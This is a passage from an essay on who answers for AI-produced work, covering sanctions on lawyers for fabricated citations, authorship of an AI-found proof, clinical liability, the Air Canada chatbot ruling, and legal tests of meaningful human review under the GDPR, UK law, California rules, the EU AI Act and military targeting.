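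Other recent penalties have stopped lawyers from practising. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a judge told her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had also neglected other clients, so the suspension was not for the citations alone. An English tribunal that banned a foreign lawyer in September probably didn't do so only for his false citations either. He had filed them while defending himself in disciplinary proceedings that followed a criminal conviction, according to Dino's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (2026).

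For most of this period, the errors kept multiplying despite the sanctions. Vaquill counted four American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Almost all of them came after *Mata*. The median sum, counting both fines and fee awards, was only $3,000. One federal appeals court wrote in March 2026 that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

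The number of cases has recently started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, but penalties were also getting heavier during those months, so they could also be a cause. If the threat of suspension were the main reason, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster than those involving people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

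Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to notice. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer drafted his briefs with a research product sold to law firms. Every case he cited was real, but three of the quotations were invented and he misdescribed two of the rulings. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed these errors.

Part of the penalty can fall on the client. Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a client's divorce appeal because of a brief, signed by the client's lawyer, that included four fictitious cases. The court did not decide whether AI had produced them.

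### Authors who must answer for the whole paper

Medical journals mostly follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. The committee says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members include journals in most fields, takes the same position and makes the human authors fully responsible for any part an AI tool produced.

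In *AI Authorship*, a January 2024 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Levy objects that human co-authors often fail this test. A statistician may barely understand the hypothesis her analysis supports, and the lead author may be unable to judge the statistics. Sometimes nobody on the paper can vouch for all of it. Journals still list these people as authors, so Levy thinks it is arbitrary to exclude an AI that made a comparable contribution.

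Under the ICMJE's fourth condition, accountability means agreeing to make sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the work. This is less demanding than being able to defend every part of a large paper, which Levy is right to say few authors could do. The statistician can meet the condition for a laboratory result she doesn't understand by asking the colleague who produced it, insisting on an answer and, if necessary, demanding a retraction. This is much closer to Kiener's duty to answer than to a guarantee that the paper is correct. Current language models can answer questions about a paper, but no one can hold them to an agreement to pursue a question years later. Levy's argument does show that contributing to a paper and answering for it are separate, and that journals use one list of names for both.

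The rule does not seem to make authors check their references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Authors are unlikely to face a penalty comparable to the fines lawyers face, and a paper has no opposing counsel with a reason to look up every source.

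### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles a decades-old question called the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which are rules that move the points of the space around. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself, and Claude constructed an operator that does not.

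Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. They also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt that version and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it.

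If the ICMJE's conditions for authorship applied to this paper, it might have no author. Claude found the proof but cannot agree to be accountable for it. The researchers can answer for it, but checking and polishing a proof is arguably not the substantial contribution that the first condition requires. Schuklenk's proposal to separate responsibility from credit would solve this problem, because the paper could credit Claude with the proof and name a researcher to answer for it.

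Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. This paper relies less than most on a person answering for it, because a reader who distrusts both Claude and Anthropic can run the checkers herself. But running them won't show whether the verified theorem is the one mathematicians were asking about. Counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces date from the 1980s, so a proof about the wrong kind of space could have passed every check and settled nothing new. The auditors therefore unpacked the definitions in the Lean version and confirmed that they matched the Hilbert-space problem. They also removed the requirement that the smaller part be closed, and the proof failed, as it should have.

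Anthropic and the researchers who confirmed the proof are the obvious ones to answer for that match, for crediting earlier mathematicians properly, and for correcting the paper if necessary. They were involved, they understand the argument, and they chose to publish. Claude's name on the paper shows readers where the proof came from, but they cannot hold Claude responsible for correcting the paper.

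### Doctors who follow or override the machine

A doctor's liability depends less on her signature than on whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so most of what is known comes from legal analysis and experiments with mock jurors.

In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered an AI system that recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and it harms the patient, she may be liable for departing from normal practice. If she gives the usual dose and the higher one would have been better, the patient is worse off but she is probably not liable. They concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That could change once following such systems becomes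 normal practice.

Jurors may judge responsibility differently from these rules. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable if she had accepted an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care did not protect her in the same way.

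Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found something similar for radiologists. In one of their invented cases, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When an AI had missed it too, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the share who did so when there was no AI. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73 per cent sided with the patient.

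A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow every warning from the machine, even when she believes it is wrong, so patients may have scans and procedures they do not need. The doctors who faced penalties for ignoring NarxCare's risk scores were under similar pressure. In such cases, holding the clinician responsible works against endorsement, because she is safest if she follows the machine's output instead of her own judgement.

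The US Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be ready to give their reasons. That is a better rule for patients, provided that boards and courts accept a good reason for overruling the AI as readily as one for following it. Patients may also be able to sue the hospital or the manufacturer. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

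### Air Canada's chatbot

Someone can also be liable for a machine's words when no person has approved them. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

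Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why the customer, Moffatt, should have known that one page was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

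The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But it provides an answer to Löhr's worry that nobody is responsible for a chatbot's promise, at least where a company puts the chatbot on its own website and a customer relies on what it says. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose chatbot gives a family the wrong appeal deadline should be responsible for putting that right, even if no caseworker signed off on the answer.

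### Does accountability make people check?

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions.

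In an earlier, less encouraging study of 25 professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) told some of them that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, and it made no measurable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. The study was also so small that it could easily have missed a modest effect of being told. Another possible explanation is that reminding professionals of a duty they have had for years has little effect. Lawyers have long had such a duty, which might help explain why fines for a few of them did so little at first.

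In a 1999 review of the wider research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it. The audience must also be well informed and care about accuracy, and people must not know its views. If people learn that they will have to explain themselves only after forming an opinion, they tend to defend what they have already decided. The lawyers in *Mata* did this when they produced copies of cases that did not exist.

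A court meets most of these conditions. Lawyers know in advance that a judge and an opponent may read what they file, and the opponent has a strong reason to look up the citations. Lawyers can also check the citations themselves. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". A lawyer may need an afternoon to do this for 15 cases, but she then knows what she is vouching for. Lawyers who follow this rule really do endorse what they file, and the court has good grounds for blaming those who don't.

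The caseworker's signature carries the same kind of responsibility under much worse conditions. The family receiving her letter can't see the file, and her agency counts how many letters she finishes. An employer may fairly require her to answer for decisions as part of her role, but if it disciplines her for errors that nobody could catch in three minutes, it has put her in a moral crumple zone. A rule like the lawyers' would work in her office only if it specified which documents she must open before signing and her quota left her time to open them. Following *Ayinde*, anyone investigating a wrong letter should also ask her manager whether the quota left her enough time.

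## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

In Europe, Britain and California, an organisation that says a person made a decision may have to show that she really took part in it. If she did not, the law treats the decision as automated and gives the people it affects extra protection. Although a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if she never read it, a caseworker's signature may not count as human involvement under these rules. A manager who sets a quota too high for caseworkers to consider each case may therefore have broken the law before anyone receives a wrong decision.

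### Decisions based solely on automated processing

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), France barred its courts in 1978 from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive extended the idea in 1995, and it is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a social benefit. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

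Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person was involved, unless that involvement was meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. One click by the caseworker is therefore not enough to take the family's letter outside Article 22. The guidelines don't say how long a review should take, but the reviewer needs enough time to open the data she is supposed to consider.

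Uber's drivers have challenged the company under this rule in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. Uber argued that its staff had decided to dismiss certain drivers for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the staff's part in those decisions little more than symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. Because the authority found that these decisions were fully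 automated, the case does not establish how much human review would have been enough to pass the test.

#### A score that others rely on

Sometimes one organisation runs the machine and a person in another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay debts. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked the company what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

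In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The EU judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never invokes it.

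The judgment partly addresses Ben Wagner's complaint that organisations can escape the rules for automated decisions by adding a reviewer. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judgment depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the scores, and that finding can be misleading. A loan officer who never looks beyond the score will refuse almost everyone with a low one, and so will a careful officer whose own enquiries nearly always confirm the score. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each officer does after seeing a low score and whether contrary evidence would change the decision.

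### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", though a minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement.

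Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decisions, let them give their side and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The ICO distinguishes this intervention, which comes after a decision, from involvement in making it. If the caseworker's review is meaningful, the family has no right under these provisions to have another person look at the decision, though it may still have an ordinary right of appeal. A false claim of human involvement could therefore leave the family without a real human review.

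The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is the most detailed of the official texts. It lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

- She assesses the decision at a point when her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
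- She takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what she did. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. By contrast, a designer can satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control without ever seeing an individual case.

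Spot checks are not enough either, since the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. If a short-staffed agency has the caseworker spend her six hours checking 12 files for half an hour each, the other 108 letters will be solely automated, and the agency will have to tell those families so. If she glances at all 120 instead, the agency can at least argue that a person took part in every decision. Yet the families might be better off with the spot checks. Those whose letters were not reviewed would know it and could ask for a person to review them, and the agency would find out how often its tool was wrong.

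For years, the ICO has also treated pressure on reviewers as relevant. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, describes earlier ICO advice that reviewers should feel confident nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A caseworker who falls behind her quota whenever she refuses a draft has some reason to fear being penalised for refusing.

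Many organisations seem to misjudge whether a person really makes their decisions. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions may help, but it is still a consultation draft. In November 2026 the regulator still described it as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice.

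The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has a chance to "accept, reject or influence" them. Giving someone a "refuse" button would therefore seem to be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, even if nobody ever presses it.

### Human involvement in California

California's privacy agency defines human involvement in its regulations, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three requirements for such involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse both the output and "any other information that is relevant" to making or changing the decision,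 and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second requirement is the most demanding, because it concerns what the reviewer does. A business could give a reviewer excellent training and full authority and still fail to meet it if she reads only the machine's output. The definition does not require her to disagree with the machine at any particular rate, so a careful reviewer who agrees every time still counts as involved. This avoids the difficulty with the finding about German banks.

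The CPPA narrowed the rules in May 2025 after widespread criticism of an earlier draft. In its official replies to comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency rejected complaints that the revised definition was still too broad. The duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool and the workplace rather than individual decisions. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be "enabled" to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

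Awareness is a modest requirement. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, warning people that AI distorts writing had no reliable effect on how often they edited its text. The caseworker could pass an examination on automation bias and still approve a wrong draft on her ninetieth file that day. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that under Article 14 a person must be able to override the system but need not be present. Article 14 also does not require anyone to override a system that is wrong.

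A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. No organisation may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's study, together they would catch about 25 per cent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

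The organisation that uses a high-risk system has its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Sterz and colleagues find several of their conditions for effective oversight in these two articles.

Neither article mentions time. A caseworker could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. Her agency might reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The caseworker seems to have the better argument, because that freedom is for putting oversight measures into practice, and a quota that defeats those measures does not serve that purpose. No court is likely to settle the point soon, because the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, according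 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That list includes tools public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says that until late 2027, only contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. That is too pessimistic about decisions that significantly affect individuals, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to such decisions.

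### Why compliance is hard to test

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum examine how to check whether an organisation has met its oversight duties. One approach is to turn Article 14 into a checklist for auditors, with items such as whether overseers understand the system's limitations. This is simple, but an organisation could satisfy every item without reducing the risks the Act is meant to address. The other is to measure whether oversight works in practice. This takes much more effort, and a good result in one workplace may not hold in another because oversight depends heavily on the setting. When they wrote, standards bodies were still developing the norms that would guide such tests.

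The way the Act divides duties makes this harder. The vendor of the benefits tool might plant errors in some drafts, give trained reviewers 15 minutes per file, and truthfully report that they caught most of the errors. The agency could then buy the tool and set a quota of three minutes. The vendor's test would be weak evidence about the review that families actually get. A useful test would have to take place in the agency's office, at its normal pace, and the agency would need to repeat it whenever it changed the tool or the quota.

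Checklists can still reveal obvious failures. If the caseworker has no access to the payslips, a checklist can show without an experiment that she can't check a family's income. Logs can help too, and Article 26 requires organisations to keep those from a high-risk system for at least six months. If the logs include when reviewers opened and approved each draft, an inspector could find the kind of evidence that exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. Long review times would prove less, since the caseworker could leave a draft open without reading it.

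### The caseworker under each test

The caseworker can refuse any draft, so she has enough formal authority for every test. She knows how often the tool is wrong but not where it tends to go wrong, and she usually has time to read only the draft. The table applies the tests to these facts, regardless of which country she works in. California's rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public agency, and the UK's test for the intelligence services is included only for comparison.

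| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Independence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence, and attention to all relevant data | To change the decision | Not specified | Not specified | Solely automated, though open to argument |
| UK, general test | Training in the system's logic and limits, and attention to relevant data | To alter each decision | Review before the decision takes effect | Discretion, and no penalty for overriding | Solely automated |
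| UK, intelligence services | None | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | None | None | Not entirely automated |
| California | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Not specified | Must act on her own analysis | No human involvement |
| EU AI Act | Ability to understand the system and interpret its output | To override or stop the system | Not specified, unless "support" includes it | Awareness of automation bias | The tool may comply, but the agency probably does not |

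California's definition gives the clearest result. According to the family's draft, their income was over the limit. If she did not open the payslips, she did not review the other relevant information, and she would fail the test however good her training was. The UK guidance gives the same result for much the same reason, but it is only a draft, and a court or minister could interpret "meaningful" differently.

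The outcome under the GDPR is less certain. The agency would argue that the caseworker reads every draft and refuses about three a day. A court might accept that as more than token involvement, especially if she clearly made some of those refusals on her own judgement. The family could reply that she approves 97 per cent of drafts, so the tool plays a determining role, as SCHUFA's scores did. But the SCHUFA judgment may not apply here, because it concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, while the benefits agency uses the tool itself.

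Under the AI Act, the vendor could comply while the agency does not. The tool might have an excellent display, a clear override and a warning about automation bias, but the agency has made proper oversight impossible. The other tests don't separate the vendor from the agency in this way, because they concern how a particular decision came about.

Under the UK criteria, a caseworker may be meaningfully involved in one decision but not in another on the same day. If a draft links directly to a payslip and she compares the figures, 30 seconds may be enough. If the next draft depends on six scanned letters that she has no time to read, she probably isn't meaningfully involved. Because the criteria apply to each decision, the agency cannot assess her work as a whole. Its records would need to show which documents she opened, since "reviewed and approved" alone would not distinguish these two files.

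The consequences of failing a test also differ between the EU and the UK. In the EU, a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, which for a benefits agency would normally be a national law with suitable safeguards. In the UK, the agency could usually keep sending automated refusal letters if it gave families the required information and access to human intervention. Neither result makes the caseworker blameworthy, because the lack of time that makes her fail the test also excuses her.

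### Human judgement over the use of force

Military rules use similar language but give less detail about the reviewer. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and need not involve manual control. The directive relies heavily on steps taken before an attack, including testing, training and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A benefits office taking the same approach would scrutinise the tool and the contract but not specify how closely anyone must read each letter.

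Campaigners have pressed for stronger international rules since they introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". A 2025 draft from the UN's expert group in Geneva combined their preferred term with that of American officials in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do next. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

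Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, but they did not get a mandate to do so. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. All 128 parties to the convention must agree, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of an all-night session that ended shortly before five in the morning. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

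The existing law of war still requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. How much they must verify depends on the circumstances, since a crew under fire can verify less than an officer working through a list of names at a desk.

Reports from Gaza suggest that people may sometimes do little checking before they approve a machine's output. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account,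 saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that its information systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and there are no public records like Cigna's to check their account against.

At 20 seconds per file, the caseworker would finish all 120 in 40 minutes. The check the officers described could catch an error only if the machine had marked a woman as a target. It would not show whether a man was a civilian. The officer had the power to refuse a target, but under California's definition there would have been no human involvement, because he did not review the other relevant information. A Californian lender would need a more thorough review than his before it could say that a person had turned down a loan.

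The officers said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choices. If so, the commanders who set this policy are responsible for much of the failure to verify targets, even though they did not approve each one. The officers have a weaker excuse than the caseworker because they knew that roughly one target in ten was wrong, and someone who cannot check whether a man is a civilian has a strong reason not to authorise killing him.
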